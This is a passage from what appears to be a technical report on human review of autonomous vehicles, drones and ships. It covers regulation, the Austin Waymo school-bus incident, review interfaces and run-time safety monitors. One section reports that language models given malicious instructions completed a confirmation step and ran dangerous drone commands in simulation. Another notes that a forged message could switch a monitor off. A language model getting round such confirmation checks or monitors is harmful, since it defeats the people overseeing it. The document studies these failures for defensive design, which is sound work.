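The supervisor doesn't have to watch the vehicle all the time, because Section 1e requires it to be able to drive in its approved area without permanent monitoring. But the supervisor must deactivate the vehicle immediately when it signals that this is necessary, so someone has to be available throughout the trip. This is less than the continuous watching that Shi and colleagues recommend in some cases.

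Germany's operating ordinance, the *Autonome-Fahrzeuge-Genehmigungs-und-Betriebs-Verordnung* (Gesetze im Internet, 2022), also covers what happens after the vehicle stops. Before ending the minimal-risk condition, the supervisor must investigate what triggered it and whether it was necessary. If the stopped vehicle itself endangers the safety or flow of traffic, someone must remove it from the road at once, and the investigation takes place afterward using the stored driving data.

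A vehicle with a defect must brake to walking pace and may then continue to its stopping place only at that speed, with its hazard lights on. At 6 km/h, reaching a lay-by 100 metres away takes a minute. Once the vehicle has stopped, only a person driving it manually may move it until the defect is repaired. The ordinance allows that person to stand outside and use a remote control, but only at walking pace and from no more than six metres away. A supervisor in a distant control room can't use this manual mode to clear the road, so someone has to travel to the vehicle.

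### Industry's objections

Bitkom, an association of more than 2,300 digital companies, argues in *Rechtsrahmen für autonomes Fahren zukunftsfest gestalten* (February 2026) that several of these rules slow the move from trials to regular service. Its members would save money under looser rules, but some of its objections point to real gaps.

An operator must prove that the supervisor can deactivate the vehicle and release manoeuvres "at any time". Bitkom points out that brief interruptions to the radio link are hard to avoid, for instance when a vehicle switches mobile networks, and that the rule doesn't make clear whether they count. A car at 50 km/h travels about 28 metres during a two-second gap. Stopping in traffic would probably be more dangerous than the gap if the car is driving normally with no request open, but the gap matters more if the car is halfway through a manoeuvre that the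 supervisor specified. Bitkom wants the law to accept continuous capability with suitable backups. A stated maximum gap, shorter during a manoeuvre, would give manufacturers a limit to test against.

Bitkom also objects to the requirement that the supervisor be a natural person with a degree or state technician's certificate in a field such as mechanical or electrical engineering. It argues that a general degree doesn't show that someone can work safely with a particular driving system, and proposes that a company should also be able to serve as supervisor, with its staff dividing the duties. The objection to the degree is persuasive, because judging whether a shuttle can pass a lorry has little to do with mechanical engineering. However, the ordinance already softens the qualification requirement by letting the supervisor use helpers without a degree if they have three years' experience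 in transport or the motor trade and pass yearly training that includes simulated faults. Making a company responsible would suit large fleets, but the company would still have to name the person who answers each request.

Bitkom's third objection is to the duty to remove a stopped vehicle at once. It wants autonomous vehicles treated like ordinary cars, which drivers may leave safely parked on the road. The duty applies only when the vehicle endangers the safety or flow of traffic, so a car parked properly at the kerb shouldn't trigger it. Because the rule covers flow as well as safety, it can also apply to a car that slows traffic without putting anyone at risk.

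The amendments of May 2026 left all these provisions in place.

### How Waymo and Tesla divide authority

In the United States, companies largely decide for themselves what their remote staff may do. According to the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, Waymo's remote staff only advise, and the company told the senator that its driving system can reject their suggestions.

Tesla told the senator that its assistants can take control of a car and drive it remotely at up to 10 mph. This counts as remote driving under the test that Shi and colleagues propose. Waymo's average delays, 150 milliseconds for US staff and 250 for overseas staff, make little difference to an assistant who spends five seconds deciding whether a car can pass a lorry. But a remote driver depends on the link to the car for every correction. The senator's report cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can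 make remote driving dangerous. In that time a car travels 1.3 metres at 10 mph and 5.4 metres at 40 mph, so a low speed limit is a sensible precaution. Tesla gave no figures for its delays, so outsiders cannot judge whether 10 mph is low enough.

Remote driving can still be useful when a car's planner finds no path out of a blocked junction. An assistant who can only advise may be unable to help, but one who can steer the car slowly to the kerb may clear the road sooner than a recovery crew. However, the vehicle's own software then no longer blocks mistaken commands, unless the designer keeps a separate collision check running.

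All seven companies said their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice, but the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates US transport accidents, found that a Waymo passed a school bus with its stop sign extended after relying on incorrect information from an assistant. A vehicle that requests help because it can't interpret a scene may have no good basis for rejecting a wrong answer. It can best check advice against things it measures itself, such as a pedestrian in its path. The German duty not to carry out a dangerous manoeuvre has the same weakness, because the road beside a school bus can look clear until a child steps out.

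Several companies said their vehicles are often designed to reach a minimal-risk condition, typically by pulling over, when they can't contact an assistant in time. The senator's office notes that this assumes the vehicle can pull over without the help it requested. None of the companies disclosed how often its assistants intervene, so outsiders can't tell how often that assumption matters.

### Drones beyond sight and autonomous ships

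The pipeline drone flies out of its pilot's sight. In August 2025, the US government proposed a rule, known as Part 108, that would make such flights routine. Ryan (2026), in *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*, reported on 3 December 2026 that the rule was still under federal review. According to the law firm Holland & Knight (2025), it would allow drones weighing up to 1,320 pounds to fly up to 400 feet above the ground with a permit or certificate from the FAA.

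The U.S. Department of Transportation describes the proposed regulations as "performance-based", which generally means that they set a required result and leave operators some choice of method. The department's summary doesn't specify whether the person in charge approves actions or vetoes them, or how long that person has to respond. Designers can't safely settle those points from the proposal, because the final text may differ.

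Until the new rule takes effect, the human's main duty is to watch the drone. Crassidis explains in *Drone Use Is About to Soar as FAA Scraps Line-of-Sight Rule* that almost everyone who flies a drone must keep it in sight, and that commercial operators need a remote pilot certificate. The pipeline flight would need a waiver or exemption, which the FAA has sometimes granted.

In May 2026, the IMO adopted a voluntary international code for autonomous cargo ships, which took effect on 1 July. Under the code, the master keeps overall responsibility for the ship at all times, even when not on board, according to MarineLink's *IMO Outlines Plans for Binding Rules for Autonomous Ships*. The IMO expects to adopt a binding version by July 2030, to take effect in January 2032.

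Baird Maritime's *IMO finalises new safety code for autonomous ships* lists alert management, watchkeeping and remote operations among the code's chapters. Anyone who designed a system around the earlier draft, as Christensen and colleagues did for their harbour vessel, should check the design against the adopted text.

Schuler (2026) writes in *IMO Adopts First-Ever Global Rules for Autonomous Ships* that an earlier review had left the master's role and the duties of remote operators unresolved. Keeping the master responsible settles who answers for the ship, but the master can't approve every action. If a ship has 20 seconds to avoid a fishing boat and a master ashore needs 30 seconds to understand the scene, the ship will have to turn without approval, and the master will still be responsible. The master should therefore help decide, before the voyage, which actions the ship may take without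 waiting.

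## Presenting the proposal so that a reviewer can catch a mistake

On 12 January 2026, a driverless Waymo in Austin, Texas, correctly stopped for a school bus and sent a question to a remote assistant. The assistant gave the wrong answer, and the car then drove past the bus while children were boarding. The way the question was presented may have made the assistant's mistake easier to make.

### "Is this a school bus with active signals?"

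The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) is investigating. According to its preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the bus was heading west at about 7:55 a.m. when it stopped in the right lane of an undivided road, with its red lights flashing and its two stop arms out. The Waymo, with nobody on board, was coming the other way and was the first vehicle to stop. Three cars then passed the bus in the lane beside it.

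After stopping, the Waymo sent remote assistance the prompt "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another car passed the bus, and an assistant in Novi, Michigan, replied "No". The Waymo then passed the bus while the stop arms were still out, and the car behind it followed. In all, six vehicles passed the bus, and there was no crash.

The NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause, despite the headline of School Bus Fleet's *NTSB Determines Human Error Led to Waymo's Illegal School Bus Passing* (2026). The assistant answered wrongly, possibly because they looked at the wrong vehicle, had a poor picture, misread the question or pressed the wrong button. Each would call for a different remedy, but the NTSB's preliminary account doesn't describe what was on the assistant's screen.

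The NTSB's investigation could take 12 to 14 months from January 2026, according to CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*, so the final report may not appear until 2027. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, self-driving safety specialist Koopman expects it to take 12 to 24 months. He notes that the NTSB's recommendations aren't binding, but that it can make separate recommendations to a manufacturer, a regulator and a fleet operator after the same event.

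Waymo's cars had already passed school buses for another reason. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo explained that cars waiting for a school bus sometimes started moving again because the software classified them as blocking the bus or another priority vehicle. The company had updated all 3,067 affected cars by 17 November 2025, eight weeks before the January incident. The filing does not mention remote assistance.

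In November 2026 NHTSA opened a query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to find out whether that update was adequate. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents the agency is examining happened after the update. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports Waymo's reply that it had received no citations since March. One wrong answer from an assistant can't explain the whole series of incidents.

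### What the question left out

The prompt combined two questions, so "No" could mean either that the vehicle wasn't a school bus or that it was one with its signals off. An assistant who couldn't see the signals might also have chosen "No" if the screen had no "can't tell" option.

The wording also gave no evidence, so the assistant could not tell whether the software had detected a stop arm, flashing lights or only a large yellow vehicle, or how confident it was. It did not explain what the car would do after each answer. A person who thinks they are labelling a picture may answer less carefully than one who knows that "No" will send a car past boarding children.

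Some of this information may have been elsewhere on the screen. Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024) describes live views from the car's exterior cameras, a 3D picture of what the car perceives and a way to rewind the available feeds. If these tools were working and the view was clear, the assistant could have checked the stop arms. The design problem would then be that the question did not prompt the assistant to look.

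Assistants need background because they join a situation partway through. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) explains that assistants answer specific requests and do not monitor vehicles continuously. An assistant who opened the live view in Austin might have seen another car drive past the bus and taken this as a sign that the road was open. That would have been weak evidence, since the local school district reported thousands of stop-arm violations in the 2025–26 school year, most of them by human drivers.

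### What a reviewable proposal shows

A reviewer needs enough information to disagree with the software for a good reason. The table applies this to the pipeline drone with the overheating motor. The temperatures and times are invented, and the failure rates come from the earlier ranking example.

| Part of the proposal | What the pilot sees | Mistake the pilot could catch |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard | Motor 3 is overheating | The software is responding to the wrong fault |
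| Evidence | 118°C on one sensor, 97°C on the other; both rising | One sensor is faulty |
| Time left | Answer within 40 seconds | The deadline ignores a change in the wind |
| Actions and costs | Surveyed field: 1.5 minutes away, drone needs collecting. Base: 5 minutes away, higher chance of failure | The list lacks a closer landing place |
| What would change the order | Base is better if the chance of failure is below 0.23% a minute | The estimated chance of failure is too high |
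| Without an answer | Drone flies to the field | People have moved into the field |

The display should include any evidence against the proposal. If it showed only the 118°C reading, the pilot would have no reason to suspect the sensor.

The proposal should also include something the software has not interpreted. A 3D picture of what a car perceives helps a reviewer find out why the car stopped, but if the software has missed a school bus's stop arm, the picture will probably lack it too. The reviewer needs the camera image to catch that mistake. A language model's written rationale can leave out the same things.

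The following illustration puts the Austin question in this form. The percentages and times are invented, and Waymo's software may not calculate them.

| Part | Illustration: what the assistant could have seen |
|---|---|
| Hazard | A school bus may be loading children on the other side of the road |
| Evidence | School bus: 97%. Stop arm out: 80%. Red lights flashing: 75%. Close-up of the arm and lights, with the last ten seconds on replay. Other cars are passing, but they may be breaking the law |
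| Time left | No urgent deadline; the car has stopped and one vehicle is waiting behind it |
| Actions and costs | Stay: a delay of about 30 seconds. Go: could hit a child and break the law if the bus is loading |
| What would change the order | Go only if the arm is folded and the lights have stopped flashing |
| Without an answer | The car stays where it is |

The assistant would then choose among "arm out or lights flashing: stay", "arm folded and lights off: go" and "can't tell: stay". A separate button could report that the vehicle isn't a school bus. Each button would name both the observation and the resulting action, so an assistant who misread the question would have another chance to notice the mistake.

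This version takes longer to read than eight words. The extra seconds matter little while the car is stopped, but a pilot with 25 seconds to avoid another aircraft couldn't spare them. The pilot's main display should show the threat and the safe directions and leave the rest for later.

The vehicle also has to behave as the last row of the table says. According to *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026), an Aurora self-driving truck performs a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the freeway, if nobody answers it. An assistant who knows this can take a little longer over an unclear picture, where they might otherwise guess to avoid leaving the truck stranded.

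### What interface studies have measured

Researchers have learned more about which interfaces people find easy to use than about which ones help them catch mistakes. *Introducing ROADS* (Colley, Westhauser and colleagues, 2025) compared three ways to guide automated cars through simulated roadworks: choosing a path the software suggested, clicking a series of waypoints, and drawing a path with the mouse. The 23 participants had an average age of 24 and no experience of remote control.

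Each participant tried every method with one, two, three and four cars needing help at once, which made 30 requests per person. The participant had 120 seconds to deal with all the requests in a trial, and each car had to travel 600 metres. The cars controlled their own speed and avoided collisions, but followed the chosen path without checking whether it led out of the roadworks.

| Average result | Choose a suggested path | Click waypoints | Draw a path |
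|---|---|---|---|
| Workload, on a 20-point scale | 6.1 | 8.0 | 9.7 |
| Usability, out of 100 | 82.5 | 65.2 | 58.5 |
| Lane deviation, summed over time | 290 | 471 | 570 |
| Lane deviation, adjusted for progress | 96 | 132 | 130 |

Choosing a path did best on every measure in the table. It also left cars waiting for the least time, while drawing left the most requests unfinished, especially with four cars. Participants preferred choosing overall. (The paper's abstract mentions lower satisfaction with this method, but in its results a lower score means greater satisfaction.)

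The first measure of lane deviation exaggerates the difference between clicking and drawing. The software measured each car's distance from the middle of a lane ten times a second and added up the measurements, so a car that took longer could have a higher total on the same path. Once Colley and colleagues adjusted for progress, lane deviation was almost equal for the two methods.

The experiment didn't test whether people can reject a bad suggestion, because the list always included at least one good path. Colley and colleagues recognise this limit and propose offering waypoints when the suggestions fail. A person who normally chooses from a list would still have to notice the failure before switching to waypoints.

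One participant asked for an option to reverse the car, although the software already let users do this by holding down the shift key. Reviewers can't choose an action they don't know about, so the layout should include visible buttons for rarely used actions.

Participants handling two or more cars spent slightly over 60% of their viewing time on the main picture and about 30% on the picture of a second car. That left at most about 10% for the list of requests and the panel that explained why a car needed help. They may have ignored the explanation because every car had the same problem. Still, an important warning is probably safer on the picture of the hazard than in a separate panel.

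Wolf and Diermeyer (2025), in *A User-Centered Teleoperation GUI for Automated Vehicles*, studied what information remote operators need. They reviewed more than 60 interfaces and sorted their contents into 57 categories. Nine experts, each with at least a year's experience of remote operation, then rated each category as irrelevant, nice to have or necessary at five stages, from self-driving through human help and back to self-driving. Five of the experts considered remote driving and the other four considered remote assistance.

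Wolf and Diermeyer used the ratings to build a display that placed extra information over the car's bonnet and along the top edge, where it would hide less of the road. The display changed from green to blue when the car needed help. In an online study, 36 people guided a car about 50 metres through a series of photographs, once with a version that showed the same information throughout and once with a version that showed less while the car drove itself. They then rated both versions and sorted the items by importance.

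Ratings like these can help a designer decide what to remove. But the experts judged only information that would be on the screen permanently, not brief warnings, and the online participants chose the waypoints themselves, so they had no faulty proposal to detect. A sensor disagreement might seem unnecessary in a general list of requirements but still be the only item that reveals a mistake.

### When people accept wrong advice

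People can follow bad advice even when they have the evidence to reject it. *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) compared people doing a simulated flight task with and without a computer that monitored the instruments and recommended actions. The computer was usually right. People who had its help were more likely to miss events that it didn't point out, and they sometimes followed its recommendations even when these contradicted their training and other, fully reliable instruments.

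The airline pilots in Olson and Sarter's study, described earlier, also missed faults in actions they were supposed to approve. The two studies suggest that putting correct evidence somewhere on the screen isn't enough to ensure that reviewers catch mistakes.

The form of the advice matters too. In *Supporting decision making and action selection under time pressure and uncertainty*, Sarter and Schroeder (2001) gave 27 pilots 20 simulated approaches in which ice formed on the aircraft. Nine pilots had no aid, nine had a display that described the icing, and nine had a display that told them what to do. Both displays helped when they were accurate. When they were wrong, pilots did worse than those with no aid, especially if the display told them what to do.

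With nine pilots in each group, the size of the difference is uncertain. But the result gives designers a reason to show "stop arm out" as well as "stay stopped", so that a reviewer knows what to check against a picture.

An explanation does not necessarily help a reviewer catch a mistake. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2021) found that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI system's recommendation whether it was right or wrong. The participants classified reviews and answered law-school admission questions, so the size of the effect may differ for remote assistants. An explanation could still make a bad proposal look better without giving the reviewer anything new to check.

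One remedy is to make people think before they see or accept the advice. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested several such designs with 199 people and found that they reduced over-reliance compared with ordinary explanations. But participants gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most. This is a reason to be cautious about the preferences in ROADS, because the interface people like best may also make it easiest to accept a wrong suggestion.

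In Austin, the car relied on the assistant's answer. The published prompt contained a question but no recommendation, so the assistant's over-reliance on the software isn't the obvious explanation for the mistake. Showing the software's own estimate might have prevented it, but in another case could lead an assistant to repeat the software's mistake. A designer could have the system ask for the assistant's observation first and show the estimate only if the two disagree. The assistant would then have to look again before the car moved.

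### One recommendation or several options

When the reviewer has to choose an action and not just report a fact, a single recommendation is quick to read but encourages a yes-or-no answer. May Mobility, a US driverless shuttle company whose reply to the senator accompanies Interiano's, lets assistants approve driving choices that the vehicle proposes outside its pre-approved behaviour, or suggest a choice themselves. Being able to suggest one matters when the vehicle's proposal is wrong, because rejecting it does not get the vehicle moving.

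Listing several proposed actions can make it easier for the reviewer to correct a wrong first choice. Suppose a planner's first choice is right in 980 of 1,000 cases, and the right action is among its top three in 995 (invented figures). In 15 of the 20 cases where the first choice is wrong, the reviewer can find the right action on the list. In the other five, the reviewer needs a way to add an action.

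The list also creates new chances to choose badly, particularly if it contains three nearly identical paths. A list is more useful when its actions differ in kind, such as waiting, reversing and taking another road. Neither Colley and colleagues nor Sarter and Schroeder compared one recommended action with a list of several, so their experiments don't establish how many options are best.

A designer can use the gap between the options' expected costs to decide how strongly to recommend one. In the earlier drone example, landing in the surveyed field had an expected cost of 20.5 units and returning to base 29.7. If the figures were 20.5 and 21, a small error in the estimates could reverse the order, so the display should present the two as nearly equal and leave both buttons unselected. If landing in the field had an expected cost of 20 and every other action more than 500, a strong recommendation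 would save the pilot time.

### Counting the reviewer's own mistakes

A reviewer can reject good proposals as well as bad ones. In an invented example, a planner makes 1,000 proposals and 20 are wrong. The reviewer catches 12 of the 20, but also rejects 29 of the 980 good ones.

| | Approved | Rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong proposal | 8 | 12 | 20 |
| Sound proposal | 951 | 29 | 980 |
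| Total | 959 | 41 | 1,000 |

Without the reviewer there would be 20 mistakes, and with the reviewer there are 37. Fewer than a third of the rejections are correct. But the number of wrong actions the vehicle carries out has fallen from 20 to eight, so whether review helps depends on the harm each kind of mistake does. Ignoring the reviewer's time, it helps when

12 × H > 29 × C

where H is the average harm from a wrong action and C is the average cost of rejecting a sound one. A wrong action must therefore be at least 2.4 times as bad as a needless rejection. If H is 100 units and C is 5, review prevents 1,200 units of harm and costs 145. If both are 10, as they might be when a car chooses between two parking spaces, it prevents 120 and costs 290.

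Delay reduces the benefit of review. In the first case, review gains 1,055 units over 1,000 proposals, or about one unit each. The drone with the hot motor lost about 5 units for every minute it waited, so at that rate a 13-second wait would erase the gain.

The calculation also assumes that the reviewer replaces every wrong proposal with a good one. If the reviewer spots 12 faults but chooses another bad action in three of those cases, only nine corrections count. A wrong action must then be at least 3.2 times as bad as a needless rejection.

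Review can become less useful as the planner improves. Suppose only two proposals in 1,000 are wrong and the reviewer's error rates stay the same. The reviewer then catches 1.2 wrong proposals on average and rejects about 30 sound ones, so review helps only if carrying out a wrong proposal is more than about 25 times as bad as rejecting a sound one. An operator who keeps the same approval rule after a software update may therefore make the service worse, even though the software has improved and the reviewer is as accurate as before.

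Reviewing only doubtful proposals can help. Suppose the planner marks 100 of the original 1,000 as doubtful, and these contain 15 of the 20 wrong ones. At the same rates, the reviewer catches nine of the 15 and rejects two or three sound proposals. Eleven wrong actions go ahead, compared with eight when the reviewer checks all 1,000, but the reviewer handles a tenth of the requests and rejects far fewer sound proposals.

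Using the planner's confidence to choose which proposals to review works only if low confidence reliably signals a mistake. If the planner gives high confidence to wrong proposals about school buses, the worst proposals will never reach the reviewer. A designer can send all proposals of a dangerous kind for review, such as passing a possible school bus, whatever the planner's confidence.

### Answers that need a second check

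If a second person independently reviewed the 959 approved proposals at the same error rates, they would catch about five of the eight remaining mistakes but reject 28 more sound proposals. Even without counting that person's time, the extra review would be worthwhile only if a wrong action were at least about six times as bad as a needless rejection.

A second check makes more sense for answers that could send a vehicle into serious danger. Wrongly telling a car to go at a school bus could kill a child, while wrongly telling it to stay usually causes a short delay. The designer can therefore let one assistant keep the car stopped but require more evidence before it moves.

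How much more depends on what the car has already detected. Suppose an assistant says "No" to 2% of buses with active signals and to 98% of those without them. The probability that the signals are active after one "No" is

0.02p / (0.02p + 0.98(1 − p))

where p is the car's estimate before it asks. For two independent answers, the designer squares 0.02 and 0.98. These rates are also invented.

| Car's estimate that signals are active | After one "No" | After two independent "No" answers |
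|---|---|---|
| 80% | 7.5% | 0.17% |
| 5% | 0.11% | 0.002% |

If passing an active bus is 10,000 times as bad as waiting needlessly, the car should go only when the probability that the bus is active is below about 0.01%. One answer isn't enough to get below that in either row. Two are enough if the car's initial estimate was 5%, but if it was 80%, the car should wait until its own evidence changes, for example because the arm folds. So the decision depends on how accurate the car's estimate is.

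The two answers must also be independent. If both assistants look at the same picture, with glare over the stop arm, the second may make the same mistake as the first. The second assistant should see a different camera view or a later moment, and should answer before learning what the first one said. If they disagree, the car can stay where it is.

A drone with a failing motor often can't wait for two people to approve a landing. Its designer could let one pilot approve a landing in a surveyed field and require a second person's check only for unusual commands, such as landing anywhere else.

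## Checking the approved command and keeping the record

Suppose the pipeline drone's pilot approves a landing in the surveyed field just as a group of walkers enters it. The approval was reasonable given what the pilot knew, but landing there is now dangerous. An approval can also arrive too late, come from someone other than the pilot, or be a mistake. Software therefore has to check the command before it reaches the flight controller and keep checking while the drone carries it out.

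### Five checks in order

| Check | What the software compares | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | The sender and proposal number with the pilot on duty and the open proposal | The answer was meant for another drone |
| Expiry | The arrival time with the deadline | The pilot answers after 38 seconds, the radio takes four more, and the deadline was 40 |
| Facts | The latest readings with those in the proposal | The chance of motor failure has risen from 0.5% to 2% a minute |
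| Fixed limits | The planned flight with limits on height, speed, area and battery | The route crosses restricted airspace |
| Independent monitor | The drone's actual movement with its limits, until it lands | A gust pushes the drone towards restricted airspace |

The first two checks are quick and don't depend on the scene. An approval should name one proposal and work only once. Otherwise someone could record a genuine approval and resend it, or an approval meant for one proposal could trigger the next. The drone should check the deadline when the approval arrives, because one sent on time can still arrive late.

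A late answer can still be useful. If the drone is already flying to the field as its fallback and the pilot's answer approves the field, it can keep going. If the pilot tells it to return to base, the drone should treat that as a new request and check whether it can still get there.

For the third check, the planner can attach the range of readings over which its proposal holds, so that not every small change in temperature cancels the approval. In the earlier cost example, landing in the field was the best action while the chance of failure was between 0.23% and 1.7% a minute. If the estimate rises from 0.5% to 0.8% while the pilot is thinking, the approval still stands. If it rises to 2%, landing at once is better, so the system should ask the pilot again or, if there is no time, take its updated fallback action.

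### The monitor in ASTM F3269

The fifth check needs its own equipment. ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), or F3269, is an aviation standard that describes how to build it. Its method, run-time assurance, lets an aircraft use software that nobody has proved safe, as long as simpler, proven parts keep the aircraft within limits. In *ASTM F3269*, Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues trace the idea to a 1998 design called the simplex architecture.

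| Part | Job | On the pipeline drone |
|---|---|---|
| Complex function | Normally controls the aircraft, but is unproven | The planner and the pilot's answer |
| Input manager | Rejects or corrects bad data | Discards a height reading that jumps 50 metres in a tenth of a second |
| Safety monitor | Detects misbehaviour and selects who has control | Measures the distance to restricted airspace |
| Switch | Passes on commands from one source at a time | Sends either the planner's commands or the recovery function's |
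| Recovery function | Keeps the aircraft safe in a simple, proven way | Stops the drone, or lands it |

The complex function can be a person, so the monitor can check an approved command the same way it checks one from the planner alone. It can check the command itself, which lets it act sooner, or the aircraft's motion, which also lets it detect a gust or a faulty motor.

The standard separates the limit that the aircraft must never cross from the threshold at which the monitor takes over. The distance between them has to leave room to stop:

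distance = v × t + v² / (2a) + e

Here v is the speed towards the boundary, t is the delay before braking starts, a is the braking rate and e is the possible position error. In an invented example, a drone flies at 12 metres a second, starts braking after half a second, slows by 3 metres a second each second and could be 5 metres from its reported position. The monitor must act 6 + 24 + 5 = 35 metres before the boundary. At 6 metres a second, 14 metres is enough, so a fixed threshold of 35 metres would keep the slower drone out of 21 metres of usable airspace. The standard also allows a threshold that changes during flight, but recommends a safety margin because the calculation may be imprecise.

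F3269 describes four possible outcomes:

1. The drone never crosses the threshold, and the planner keeps control.
2. It crosses the threshold, the recovery function brings it back, and the planner regains control.
3. It crosses the threshold, and the recovery function keeps control but stays within the limit.
4. It crosses the limit, which means the run-time assurance system has failed.

In the second case, control could switch back and forth between the two controllers if the planner keeps steering the drone towards the boundary. The standard calls for designers to prevent this. They could return control only when the drone is 45 metres from the boundary, much as hysteresis stops an alert from flickering.

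The recovery function also has to suit the fault, so hovering is a poor choice for a drone with a hot motor. F3269 allows several recovery functions and requires a rule for choosing among them, such as picking the one with the lowest risk. Nagarajan and colleagues explain that the complex function may operate only where at least one monitor can detect trouble and at least one recovery function can deal with it. A drone whose only recovery function is landing therefore shouldn't fly over a lake.

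They add that the monitor, switch and recovery function need the same level of assurance as the complex function would need on its own. Providing that assurance takes less work because these parts are simpler. A program that stops a drone is much easier to test than one that plans an inspection. But a simple monitor checks only the limits it has been given, so it can keep the drone out of restricted airspace and still not detect that the approved field is full of walkers.

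### Adding remote help through an arbitration graph

*Human-Aided Trajectory Planning for Automated Vehicles through Teleoperation and Arbitration Graphs* (Le Large, Brecht and colleagues, 2025) shows how to add human approval to existing driving software without rewriting its planner. An arbitration graph is a tree of behaviours, such as following a lane, with arbitrators that choose among them by priority or cost. An invocation condition determines when each behaviour can start, and a commitment condition determines whether it can continue.

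The researchers added remote help as the behaviour with the highest priority. It starts when the car has stood still for 25 seconds and continues until the operator hands back control:

1. The car requests help and stays where it is.
2. The operator examines the camera pictures and the planner's limits, then changes a limit.
3. The planner calculates a path within the new limits and sends it to the operator.
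4. The operator approves the path or changes the limits again.
5. The car follows the path while the operator watches, ready to stop it.
6. The operator checks what the car would do next and hands back control.

In one simulation, the car mistook a smoking manhole cover for an obstacle and stopped after six seconds. It requested help at 31 seconds, received the new limit at 57 and the approval at 61, and was driving itself again at 78. It stood still for 55 seconds, including 25 before it requested help. In the other simulation, a concrete barrier blocked the lane, and the operator let the planner use the shoulder.

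The operator sees the path after the planner has calculated it, so they can catch errors in how the software interpreted their input. The operator's desk also keeps resending the approval while the car moves, to guard against connection problems. A car could use this to stop when the approvals stop arriving, whereas a single approval would still apply after the connection failed.

The method worked in two simulated scenes, but these don't show how often it would fail. Le Large and colleagues also leave open what should happen if the scene changes after the operator's input. In the manhole example, the planner accepts a path through a detected object, and the new limit stays in force until the operator hands back control. If a pedestrian then walked out of the smoke, the operator might have to notice and stop the car. The researchers plan to add an automatic check of each path, with fallbacks.

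### A safety layer between language models and drones

*An LLM-Agnostic, MAVLink-Based Drone Command and Control Interface and Agentic Harness* (Ramos Silva and Burke, 2026) describes a server that passes commands from language models to the ArduPilot and PX4 autopilots. The server treats the model as an untrusted source of commands because it can make things up or follow malicious instructions. It checks each command's sender, the drone's state, the sender's permissions, any required confirmation, the limits on height and speed, and a geofence, which is a boundary the drone may not cross. If a command fails a check, the server refuses it, names the rule it broke and suggests a remedy. If the checking software breaks down, the server blocks the command.

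Dangerous commands, such as cutting the motors, need a second message to confirm them. Commands to land or return don't, so confirmation can't delay an emergency response. When the server has no recent data from the drone, it still accepts commands to land, return or hold, but rejects commands to start a new flight elsewhere.

That is a sensible default, but it would stop the pipeline drone from flying to its surveyed field. The drone would have to return to base or land at once, and both options had higher expected costs in the earlier example. A designer could make an exception for landing sites checked before the flight.

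The checks took so little time that speed is a poor reason to leave them out. Their median delay was 0.12 milliseconds, while a model's command typically took 211 milliseconds to complete with one simulated autopilot and 377 with the other.

The server passed all 29 of the researchers' safety tests, including four that required it to allow a legitimate command. In 110 simulated trials, models received a request to fly far outside the permitted area, and no drone left it. If the trials were independent, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 2.7% (at 95% confidence).

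Confirmation was less reliable than the fixed limits. When the researchers gave models malicious instructions, the limits on height, speed and area always held, but some models persisted, completed the confirmation step and carried out dangerous commands on the simulated drone. The server sent its confirmation request to the same model that had given the command. Ramos Silva and Burke conclude that confirmation should use a separate channel, which they leave for future work. A system that relies on a pilot's approval should likewise send the request directly to the pilot, and the planning software should not be able to answer it.

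The researchers wrote the safety tests themselves and ran them on a simulated drone, and they acknowledge that no outside team tried to defeat the system. Drones can measure height from sea level or from the take-off point, and five times a mix-up between such measures in the researchers' own code turned "20 metres above home" into a command to fly underground. A height limit protects the drone only if the check and the autopilot measure height from the same point.

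### When a monitor blocks a correct decision

Critics can object that the reviewer may be right when the monitor is wrong, as in the manhole example. A monitor that blocked every path through a detected object would have left the car stuck. *Runtime Safety Assurance Using Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes a wider trade-off between safety and efficiency, in which a very cautious monitor switches to the recovery function too readily.

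One reply is that people also make mistakes that a monitor can catch. F3269 gives the example of a system on US Air Force F-16s that takes control when the aircraft is about to hit the ground and returns it once the aircraft is clear. The standard classes the pilot as the unproven part because even a licensed pilot can become disoriented or lose consciousness. The system doesn't evaluate the pilot's plan, and because it waits until the last moment to act, it will rarely block a correct decision.

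Designers can also leave the pilot some control over the monitor. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) lists requirements for this kind of ground-collision system. The pilot must be able to interrupt a recovery, turn the system off and choose the level of protection, and the system must not start a recovery during landing or aerial refuelling.

These replies are weaker for a remote pilot. An F-16 pilot can look at the ground and has the controls within reach, but a remote pilot may see a delayed picture and may lose the link before being able to interrupt anything. If an ordinary message can turn the monitor off, anyone who forges that message can turn it off too.

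A better approach is to decide for each limit whether a person could have information that the monitor lacks. Nothing a pilot knows can shorten a drone's stopping distance. But where a pilot may have good reason to break a rule, such as a rule against entering a restricted zone, the system could accept a second confirmation through a separate channel.

If the car mistakes smoke for an obstacle, the operator could cancel only that detection, in that place, for a short time. The car could then drive through the smoke and still brake for a pedestrian. Whenever the monitor refuses a command, it should give the reason and the nearest permitted action, because a pilot with 12 seconds left has no time to work them out.

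### What the audit record should contain

The table below is an invented record for the pipeline drone. The alert began at 10:42:07, and the pilot had until 10:42:48 to answer.

| Part of the record | Sample entry | What an investigator could check |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Motor 3: 118°C on sensor A, 97°C on sensor B, both rising. Battery 46%. Wind 9 knots | Whether the software had the right facts |
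| Software version | Planner 4.2.1, cost table 7, landing-site map of 3 May | Whether a known fault or an old map affected the proposal |
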